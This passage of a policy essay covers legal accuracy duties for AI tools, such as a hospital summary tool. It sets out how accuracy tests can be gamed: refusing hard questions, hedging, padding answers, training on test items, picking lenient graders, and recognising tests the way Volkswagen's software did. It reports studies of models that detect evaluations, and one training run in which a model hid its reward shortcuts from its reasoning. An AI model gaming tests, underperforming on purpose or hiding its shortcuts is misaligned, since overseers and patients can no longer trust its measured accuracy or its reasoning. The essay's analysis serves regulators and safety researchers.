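Retests need their own limit. Suppose the tool's true error rate is 2%, twice the permitted rate, and the regulator has to prove a breach from 1,000 summaries. The tool then passes 16% of the time, so a provider that could keep retrying would have an even chance of passing within four attempts without improving the tool. If it had to pass twice in a row, as suspended laboratories do, its chance of doing so on any two tests would be less than 3%. The regulator should also count the errors from abandoned tests, or a provider could stop any test that began to go badly.

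A fine based on the harm done above the limit would be better than a fixed fine, under which a provider with a severe error rate of 1.1% would pay as much as one with a rate of 6%. With a limit of 1%, a tool that hospitals used for a million summaries a year would produce 5,000 excess errors if 1.5% of the summaries had severe errors. At an average harm of €10,000 each, the fine would be €50 million. It would have to be higher if tests caught only some breaches, because otherwise the provider would profit on average from taking the risk.

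Withdrawal is the hardest sanction to use well because patients still need summaries. In the earlier comparison, doctors made major errors in 4% of their summaries and the tool in 3%. If the limit were 2%, the tool would fail, but withdrawing it would return patients to doctors' summaries, which contain major errors more often. A regulator should compare the tool with whatever would replace it, and give hospitals time to switch unless the danger is immediate.

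### Updates between tests

A test result describes one version of a product, and providers may change their systems many times a year. If a provider released a bad update just after a test, hospitals would produce about 333,000 summaries before the next test four months later. If the update raised the rate of severe errors from 0.5% to 1.5%, those summaries would contain more than 3,300 additional severe errors.

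The certificate has to cover the whole system. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. New instructions or a different search method could therefore change the hospital tool's error rate as much as a new model would. If the provider rents the model from a company that replaces it, the provider may not control every change.

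Freezing the product between tests would be simple but would delay repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration offers a compromise for medical software. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and the result each change must achieve. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

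Under such a plan, the hospital tool's provider could run the old and new versions on the same records and have clinicians check only the claims that differ. The provider should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test. If each update were allowed to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could raise the severe error rate from 0.5% to 1.5% without breaking the rule.

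The regulator could also grade 300 randomly chosen summaries from ordinary use each month, which takes about 50 hours. If it ordered a full retest whenever it found five or more severe errors, a tool with a severe error rate of 0.5% would trigger a needless retest in about 2% of months. A tool whose rate had risen to 1.5% would trigger a retest within two months about 72% of the time.

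## How developers could pass the test without becoming more truthful

Monthly samples and retests protect patients only if a lower measured error rate means fewer false claims. A provider can often lower the measured rate without reducing false claims, sometimes through dishonesty and sometimes as an ordinary result of training a model towards whatever the test rewards.

| Tactic | Measure it defeats | Main counter |
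|---|---|---|
| Refusing hard questions | Errors per answer given | Report coverage beside the error rate |
| Hedging everything | Accuracy of hedged claims | Cap the share of hedged claims |
| Padding with safe truths | Errors per claim | Also count answers with an error |
| Training on the test | Any fixed set of questions | Secret questions, used once |
| Calling severe errors minor | Limits on severe errors | Outside graders who also regrade old cases |
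| Picking the grader, the sample or the best attempt | Any test the provider controls | The regulator picks, and counts every attempt |
| Excluding risky uses | Any duty limited to a category | Judge by actual use |
| Behaving better in tests | Any test the system can recognise | Sample ordinary use |

### Refusing hard questions

Suppose a law lets a chatbot be wrong in at most 5% of its answers. One system answers all 1,000 test questions and gets 158 wrong, or 15.8%. Eight of those errors are on the easiest 400 questions. If the provider makes the system decline the other 600, its error rate falls to 8/400, or 2%, and it passes. Its answers to the 400 questions are no more accurate than before, and users lose 450 right answers along with 150 wrong ones.

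The improvement is partly real, because the system no longer gives the 150 false answers. Users are better off if a false answer does more than three times as much harm as a missing right one. But they should know that the system declines 60% of questions.

An error rate alone doesn't show whether a model is right more often or just abstains more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two small open models that each described people, places and things correctly 38.8% of the time. Gemma-2-9B hallucinated in 58.67% of cases and abstained in about 3%, while Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 30% and abstained in about 31%.

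A law could require providers to publish coverage with the error rate, and could set a minimum coverage. But coverage doesn't show whether a system declines the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. A second version of each question replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that abstains for good reasons should do so far more often in the second version.

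With the right answer available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised it by only five percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Astra's caution was not worthless, since it also had the highest share of right answers among those it gave. (Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.)

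An examiner could test the hospital tool in the same way, with two copies of a patient's record, one without the blood group. If the tool writes "blood group not recorded" for both, it is not reading the record.

### Hedging everything

One possible calibration rule for the hospital tool would require at least 99.5% of its unhedged claims and 75% of its "probably" claims to be right. The tool could satisfy this rule by writing "probably" before all 20,000 claims, since 99.5% of them are true. A doctor who used to check 400 doubtful claims could no longer tell which claims to check first.

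The rule could prevent this by also setting a maximum, such as allowing no more than 90% of "probably" claims to be right. A provider could get around that too. Suppose only 200 of the tool's 400 doubtful claims are right, which is 50% and clearly fails. If the tool also writes "probably" before 400 certain facts, such as patients' ages, the share rises to 600 out of 800, or 75%, which passes.

A cap on hedged claims would prevent this. If the cap were 3% of all claims, the tool could hedge only 600 of them, not 800. But more claims are doubtful at a hospital with many illegible notes, and a tool that had reached the cap would have to state any further doubtful claims as facts or omit them. The cap therefore has to vary with the quality of the records.

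### Padding answers with safe truths

An answer that makes ten claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 10%. If the system adds ten trivial truths, the rate halves:

$$\frac{1}{10} = 10\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{10+10} = 5\%$$

The false claim is still there. With 90 trivial truths, the answer would have an error rate of 1%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, raised a Mistral model's score on FActScore by training it to fill its biographies with obvious statements. FActScore is an automatic grader that splits a biography into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The model's score rose from 54% to 83%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82% after the same training.

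Their remedy is a filter that removes obvious and repeated claims before the grader counts the rest. With it, the padded Mistral biographies scored 36% and GPT-2's less than 1%. But the filter also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions from 83% to 71%, so a regulator that adopted such a filter would have to reset its error limit. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by rewarding a model for making each part of an answer necessary as well as correct.

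A simpler protection against padding is to measure the share of summaries that contain any false claim. Adding true claims cannot lower that share, because a single false claim makes the whole summary count as wrong. But developers could still lower it by omitting claims, since a summary with five claims has fewer chances to be wrong than one with 20. The best rule would limit both this share and the share of individual claims that are false, and would list the facts that every summary must contain.

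### Training on the test

A model that has seen the test questions in training can recite the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models for this on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, and in one case reproduced the original's misspelling of "example". It recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this way.

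The researchers then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for any question a model had recited. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. Giving no credit is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have answered some of those questions anyway. The recitation doesn't prove that Baidu meant to cheat, since copies of popular tests circulate on the web and can enter training data by accident.

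A developer can also train a system for a test without using its questions. When the same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly altered versions of familiar programming tasks, its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68%. A medical tool could similarly learn to handle the tidy, invented records in an official test but still do badly on real ones.

The usual defence against memorisation is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models were much worse at guessing hidden parts of newly generated problems than of problems in existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorised less of the new material.

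Keeping the test secret creates problems. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider sees every question during the test, so the examiner can safely use each one only once. A provider also can't challenge a wrong reference answer that it isn't allowed to see. The examiner could publish each set of questions after the test and allow time for objections. If each new set differs in difficulty, a change in the error rate may come from the questions. Running an old version of the tool on the new set would show how much of the change they caused.

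### Calling severe errors minor

The hospital tool makes a severe error in 0.5% of its summaries under the strict definition, and a major error in about 3% under the broader clinical definition. If the law set a limit of 1%, the tool would pass only under the strict definition. Even with a fixed definition, a provider's own graders would have to use their judgement. They might call a missing allergy minor because they assume any doctor would have asked the patient about allergies.

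An outside grader should therefore rate severity without knowing how close the tool is to its limit. The regulator should also watch the total number of errors. If the tool still makes 100 false claims in 1,000 summaries but the number of major ones falls from 44 to 10, either the provider has fixed the dangerous errors or the graders have become more lenient. The regulator could tell which by giving the new graders some of last year's cases, mixed in with the new ones. This would take little extra work, because graders rate only errors that somebody has already found.

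### Choosing the grader, the sample and the attempt

Some automatic graders are easy to game. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six programs that score summaries against their sources. For most of them, adding true sentences from the source to an inaccurate summary raised the score about as much as correcting the error. Some programs also gave higher scores to summaries that ended with a phrase that added no information. In a hand-picked example, one program's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when the researchers added a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document.

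The most resistant grader was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model. But when a source contradicted what the model had learned in training, it sometimes gave a higher score to the summary that agreed with its training than to the one the source supported. This happened in about 3% of such cases. When the source was factually correct, the model scored the unsupported summary higher 0.2% of the time. The difference matters in medicine, where a record may correctly describe a very unusual patient.

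A provider that could choose among these programs would have a reason to pick a lenient one. The regulator should therefore choose the grader and test it by planting errors and counting how many it catches. The regulator should also draw the sample, because a provider could otherwise fill it with short records, which the hospital tool handles best.

A provider can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. The site let a few favoured companies withdraw scores they didn't like, and did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere,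 a competitor of these companies. Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences rather than accuracy, but publishing only the best of many results would distort an accuracy test in the same way.

The effect can be large. Suppose a provider submitted 27 versions of the hospital tool, each with twice the permitted error rate and a 16% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passed would be:

$$1-(1-0.16)^{27} \approx 99\%$$

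Singh and colleagues would ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. For a legal test, the provider should have to register the version before testing starts and sell that same version afterwards. These rules would make honest experiments more awkward, so the provider should remain free to run as many informal tests as it likes, provided it doesn't present their results as proof of compliance.

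### Moving risky uses outside the rule

Suppose four of the hospital tool's five severe errors concern drug doses, and the provider adds "Not for use with medication" to its terms. The tool still writes doses, and doctors still read them. But if the test then leaves out medication, the measured severe error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% of summaries.

The provider could also describe the product as an administrative aid, which could take it out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category and so remove the accuracy duty.

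A law can counter this by accepting an exclusion only if the software enforces it. For example, a medical tool could exclude dosing by deleting doses and referring the doctor to the drug chart, but not by merely warning about doses. For general chatbots, the law could instead apply the medical standard once usage records show that a set share of conversations concerns health. But people often ignore instructions, and a provider should not be held responsible for every use it tried in good faith to prevent.

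### Behaving better when someone is testing

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from the 2009 to the 2015 model years with software that detected emissions tests. It monitored signals including steering, speed and air pressure. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

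The laboratories measured emissions accurately, so better instruments there would not have exposed the fraud. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads, and their report came out in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

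A provider of medical software could have a similar motive. In an earlier example, an automatic check costing €0.50 per summary catches four of the hospital tool's five severe errors per 1,000 summaries. Running it on a million summaries a year costs €500,000, but running it only on the 1,000 in the official test costs €500. If the provider checked only those 1,000, the test would find one severe error per 1,000 summaries while patients were exposed to five.

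The provider might not even need to write special software, because language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. For every model, a simple classifier using this activity could pick out the test prompt from a pair of one test prompt and one ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

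Models can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unasked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11% for Opus 4.5. An examiner who only searched the models' answers for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

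Most of this research concerns dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and it doesn't show that models state fewer falsehoods when they recognise that their accuracy is being tested. But developers take the general problem seriously. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its newest models, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### The same result without cheating

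A developer can produce many of these effects while honestly trying to improve its model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025) trained a small Llama model at Meta to make more accurate statements. They rewarded it for the share of its claims that an automatic checker could support, plus a small bonus for the number of supported claims. The supported share rose from 45% to 74.5%.

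But another model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The trained model had learned to add true but general statements. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers then replaced the bonus for detail with one for answers that were better than the original model's. The share of claims that were supported was now 68.1%, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. Both versions made between 10 and 11 unsupported claims per answer, about half the 22 made before training, but the padded version would have scored six points higher in a test that counted errors per claim.

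Training can also hide the evidence of a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

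If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure is the likely cause. The experiment was small, and no released model came from it.

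A duty of truthfulness could create the same pressure. If a regulator fined a provider whenever its model's reasoning showed that an answer was a guess, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to leave that out of its reasoning. The regulator should penalise the false claim in the summary and not what appears in the reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

A court could distinguish gaming from honest optimisation by asking whether the provider would have made the same change if nobody were testing. A provider may have good reason to decline questions about obscure people anyway, but not to run a safety check only on test records. The provider's internal messages and its candour with the examiner would also be relevant. Whether or not it gamed the test, the provider should have to fix the problem and take a new test, since an accidental gap between test results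 and ordinary use is just as dangerous to patients. Only deception should bring an additional penalty, because some gap is almost unavoidable and a law that treated every gap as fraud would punish careful providers too.

### Sampling real use

The strongest defence is to grade what the tool writes for real patients. If the examiner picks the summaries afterwards, the tool can't detect which ones will be graded. The provider can't train on the records of patients who have not yet arrived, and it can't replace a difficult ward with an easy one. Europe drew a similar lesson from the Volkswagen case and began requiring on-road emissions tests in 2017.

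The main drawback is the risk to patients' privacy. Removing names before grading protects patients, but it can hide errors. If an allergy note in Mrs Smith's record belongs to somebody else, the best clue may be the other patient's name at the top of the page. It would be better for graders to work inside the hospital on complete records and send out only error counts and anonymous descriptions. That requires secure access, staff the hospital trusts, and a legal basis for reading the records.

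The method is harder to apply to a general chatbot. People tell chatbots things they would not want an examiner to read, and examiners often have no record to check the answer against. An examiner could ask users to donate conversations, but those who agree may ask easier or less embarrassing questions than those who refuse. Real use also contains few examples of rare dangers, so regulators would still need some invented cases.

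### Penalties and whistleblowers

Sampling will not catch every deception. If the hospital tool's provider saves about €500,000 a year by running its check only during tests, and has a 20% chance of being caught, a fine below €2.5 million leaves the deception profitable on average. The harm is much greater than the saving, because patients would face 4,000 additional severe errors in a million summaries, or €40 million at €10,000 each.

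The penalty for deceiving the examiner should also be larger than the penalty for failing the test. Otherwise, a provider that expects to fail has little to lose by cheating. But heavy penalties can discourage a provider from investigating its own product, because checking whether its model behaves differently in tests may create evidence against it. The law could waive the additional penalty for a provider that finds such a difference and reports it promptly.

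Employees are often the first to know when a company cheats on a test. Some Volkswagen engineers understood what the company's software did, but it was on American roads for about six years before the company confessed. A law could ban retaliation, let staff report to the regulator despite confidentiality agreements, and pay them a share of any fine. American car safety law already offers such payments, and in 2021 the road safety regulator awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who reported problems with the company's handling of recalls.

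Rewards attract some weak or mistaken reports, and investigators need time to sort them. Staff may also reveal trade secrets or patients' details, which is a reason to protect reports to the regulator more strongly than posts on social media. Existing protection for AI workers can be narrow. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, and a rigged test of hospital summaries would not normally count as either.

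## Free speech and the danger of officials deciding what is true

A legal duty of truthfulness requires someone to decide which statements are false. That power is small when a grader checks a hospital summary against a patient's record, but much larger when an official can fine a provider after deciding that its chatbot's account of a war, an election or a vaccine is false. A government with that power might punish true statements that embarrass it. Even an honest official could suppress a true statement that most experts still reject.

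### Capture and frozen belief

Evans and colleagues want truthfulness standards, but they compare the worst version to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In one scenario they describe, a government appoints politically sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that rules on disputed statements, and these judges make slanted rulings. Later judges follow the rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems the body has already approved, so the slant outlasts the government that introduced it. A captured certifier could require "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor individual claims.

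China's national standard for generative AI shows how easily one test can cover both truth and politics. Its 90% pass mark applies to subversion as well as to false and harmful information.

Regulators can also entrench false beliefs without any bad intent. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. If a regulator had taken its reference answers from that guidance, it would have penalised chatbots for saying it was airborne, which turned out to be right. Providers would then have trained their models to repeat the guidance, and fewer people would have seen the evidence against it.

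Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- AI systems may express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a note that the official adjudicators would probably call it false. A ban on an opinion whatever the caveat is a warning sign.
- Adjudicators rely on evidence rather than precedent.
- Several bodies judge truthfulness, or a decentralised system does, so that no single group controls the result.
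- The rules do not spread to human speech, for example by making people have an AI assistant vouch for what they say.

They concede that more bodies also give a political group more targets. Suppose each of three bodies has an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is 27%, but the chance that at least two are is only 2.8%. Three bodies are therefore safer than one if a penalty needs a majority, but more dangerous if any of them can impose it alone. The calculation is too optimistic if the same government appoints all three, because the risks are then not independent.

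Evans and colleagues also argue that restricting AI speech does less harm than restricting human speech, since people can still say what a chatbot is not allowed to. This argument weakens as people get more of their information from chatbots.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The United States has recently had a real dispute of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of that month. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning:

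1. Providers present their systems, explicitly and implicitly, as built to do what users ask, faithfully and accurately, within the limits of technology and resources.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect the system to aim for accuracy and not for a hidden ideological goal.
3. A provider that secretly steers its system towards such a goal may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a model trained to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.
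4. The provider can avoid deception by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough.
5. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and a state law that requires deception gives way to federal law.

The FTC's main example of such a state law is Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems, which the state rewrote in May 2026. The FTC fears that developers will distort their systems' outputs to avoid liability under the act.

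Despite its title, the proposal would do little about ordinary errors. It attributes hallucinations to technical limits and does not treat them as illegal in themselves, although misrepresenting how often they happen may be. If the hospital tool invented an allergy, the FTC would have no case under this theory. It might have one if the provider understated the tool's error rate or secretly instructed the tool to play down complaints about the hospital.

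The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, warns against such a broad exemption because developers may become able to prevent hallucinations by design. They already can to some extent, as the SimpleQA results for OpenAI's more cautious model show. A provider that trains a model to guess so that it ranks higher on a leaderboard has arguably put its own aim ahead of the user's.

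The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not seem to have become final by early December 2026. At the end of August, its Federal Register entry still called it a proposal and gave no effective date. Even a final version would not create new law. BCLP (2026), another law firm, describes policy statements as the least binding guidance an agency can give.

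### The case for the Commission

Users cannot see how a provider has steered a model. If a drug company paid a provider to make its medical chatbot favour the company's products, each answer might look reasonable, and users would not know why the same brand kept appearing. FDD, a Washington think tank, argues in its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

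The FTC could also prove a case like this without deciding which drug works best. It would need to show the instruction that favoured the sponsor and the advertising that promised impartial advice. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, stresses that the legal analysis covers statements about models, not statements by them. A company may build a chatbot with any politics it likes, as long as it does not imply otherwise. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, does not support the proposal, so his narrow reading deserves some weight.

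Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer constitutional objections similarly, by saying that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution does not protect, and not editorial judgement.

### What the critics say

The FTC can't call an output distorted without some idea of what the undistorted output would be. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, argue that no such baseline exists, because post-training always depends on developers' judgement about which answers are better. They accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but think it makes no more sense to call a whole language model accurate than to call a search engine's ranking accurate.

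That goes too far, because an examiner can measure a model's error rate on a defined set of questions, even though no single rate describes everything the model does. The groups' argument is stronger for subjects where people disagree over which facts matter.

They also ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency announces that newspapers claim to report the truth, that readers rely on this, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection. The comparison is weaker for commercial aims, since the FTC already expects people to disclose paid endorsements.

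The proposal also targets particular political views. It warns against companies that suppress accuracy for the sake of "so-called 'equity'", and the order behind it came from a president with strong views on the subject. The three groups point out that a later Commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. This is close to the capture that Evans and colleagues feared. Moriarty notes that the FTC currently has no commissioners from the opposing party to object.

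Some changes to a model's output make it more accurate. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. It also argues that hiring discrimination is conduct, so banning it does not force anyone to say something false. The attorneys general add that people expect the products they buy to comply with the law.

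ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes the first two steps. It generally opposes heavy regulation and, like the FTC, wants uniform national rules, but it finds little evidence that providers promise accuracy. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and several other providers include similar warnings in their terms. ICLE thinks a court might dismiss a slogan such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery. These warnings are a better defense against a complaint about errors than against one about hidden aims, because they do not tell users that a provider has deliberately steered the answers.

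The FTC has no survey showing what users expect. It also faces an awkward precedent from its own 1984 case on tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. Its staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, but the Commission refused to treat pure silence as deception, because the concept of deception would then expand "virtually without limits". Moriarty argues that the AI proposal depends on much the same kind of implied promise. If the proposal succeeded, the FTC could equally claim that every chatbot implicitly promises to keep data secure or to ignore advertisers' interests.

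The argument about state laws is the weakest. Federal law can override a state law by implication if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. But under the FTC's fourth step, a company could obey Colorado's law and disclose that it did. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. The FTC could still argue that such laws are an obstacle because they encourage changes that are hard to disclose fully. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that branch of the doctrine "incoherent" when he represented Virginia.

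### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the power of American governments to restrict speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, a court usually asks whether the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test.

Courts have not settled whether this protects a chatbot's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to show and how. Some lower courts have protected search results for similar reasons. ICLE, the ACLU and the digital rights groups argue that developers make comparable choices when they train a model. But in a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the choices to an AI.

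A federal judge in Florida faced the question more directly in May 2025. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of talking with Character.AI's chatbots had sued the company. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

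The ACLU cites two other rulings, from California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026, that protected AI-generated political content. But in those cases people had used AI to make satire and other messages of their own, so the rulings offer little guidance on chatbots that invent facts without being asked to.

If the output is protected speech, its falsity alone does not remove the protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law used to prosecute a man for falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices rejected any general exception for false statements beyond established categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury. Two more agreed that the law was invalid but would give governments more room to restrict falsehoods about easily verified facts than about history, religion or the social sciences.

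US courts would therefore probably strike down a statute that fined companies for every false answer from a general chatbot. A limit on errors in medical summaries would be much more likely to survive, because the facts are easy to check and the danger is physical. The closest existing model may be the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile reports on people to follow reasonable procedures to make those reports as accurate as possible. The FTC has used it against RealPage, whose automated tenant screening wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. According to the ACLU, courts have repeatedly upheld the act as a regulation of commercial speech, but the cases it cites concerned marketing lists and old arrest records, not the accuracy duty.

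Advertising has less protection, and false or misleading advertising has none. Even the critics of the proposal accept that the FTC may act against a false claim about what a product can do, as it did with Workado. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI is not exempt from this law.

Governments can also make companies publish information about their products. Courts are fairly lenient about this if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", but stricter if a company has to take a position. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation.

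A duty to publish a result such as "5 of 1,000 summaries had a severe error", with the definition of "severe", would probably count as factual, unlike a duty to confess an ideological aim. The three digital rights groups suggest that governments might instead require providers to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model. Because that text already exists, providers would not have to profess a belief. The groups consider today's benchmarks too unreliable to require providers to publish the results, but that objection is weaker for a narrow test that checks summaries against patients' records.

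The government has more freedom when it buys a model for its own use, so the "truth-seeking" terms in federal contracts raise fewer constitutional problems than they would in a law that applied to everyone.

### Europe starts from a different balance

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects free expression, but it expressly allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to protect health, reputation and other interests. Judges weigh the restriction against its purpose, with no strong presumption against rules about content. Germany's Constitutional Court goes further by denying protection to factual claims that are deliberately or demonstrably untrue. A duty of truthfulness for medical software would therefore be easier to justify constitutionally in Europe.

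European judges are still wary of ruling on history. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted convictions for denying the Holocaust. But in 2015 it ruled that Switzerland had violated the rights of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician convicted after he called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The court said it did not have to decide whether the killings were genocide.

### How much official judgement each duty needs

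The duties below run from the least official judgement of truth to the most.

| Duty | What an official has to decide |
|---|---|
| Supporting an advertised figure | Whether the company's own tests justify its number |
| Taking reasonable steps | Whether the precautions were sound |
| Limiting errors against a supplied document | Whether the summary matches the record |
| Liability for one statement | Whether one disputed fact is true |
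| Limiting errors on general knowledge | The right answers to thousands of questions |
| Avoiding falsehoods on contested history or politics | Which side is right |

A requirement only to warn that outputs may be wrong would go above the first row, since an official only has to check that the warning is there. Calibration and comparison with human experts have no rows of their own because both need reference answers. They belong with the third row if those answers come from a patient's record and with the fifth if they come from an official question bank. Having doctors or historians grade the outputs shifts the judgement from officials to a profession, but somebody still has to choose the graders.

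The number of people a mistake affects matters too. If a court wrongly decides that a publisher cheated its customers, the ruling binds the two sides, and the loser can appeal. If a regulator puts a wrong answer in its question bank, every provider has a reason to teach that answer to its models. Liability for individual statements is therefore less dangerous than an official bank of general knowledge questions, even though a judge may have to examine each statement more closely.

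The FTC's proposal could belong at either end of the table, depending on the evidence. If investigators find a secret instruction that contradicts a company's advertising, their task is close to checking an advertised figure. If they have only the answers, they must decide what a neutral account of a "historical injustice" would have been, which is the last row. A legislature could allow only the first kind of case by requiring proof of both the instruction and the advertising claim it contradicts, and forbidding the agency to infer steering from the answers alone. Some providers would escape liability by leaving no written instruction, but officials would not have to decide which account of history is neutral.

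A question bank for general chatbots could similarly leave out contested subjects. A regulator might drop any question on which qualified graders disagree, and test only whether the chatbot admits the disagreement. But a political appointee could then protect a falsehood about vaccines by appointing a few graders who believe it, so somebody would still have to judge which disagreements are genuine.
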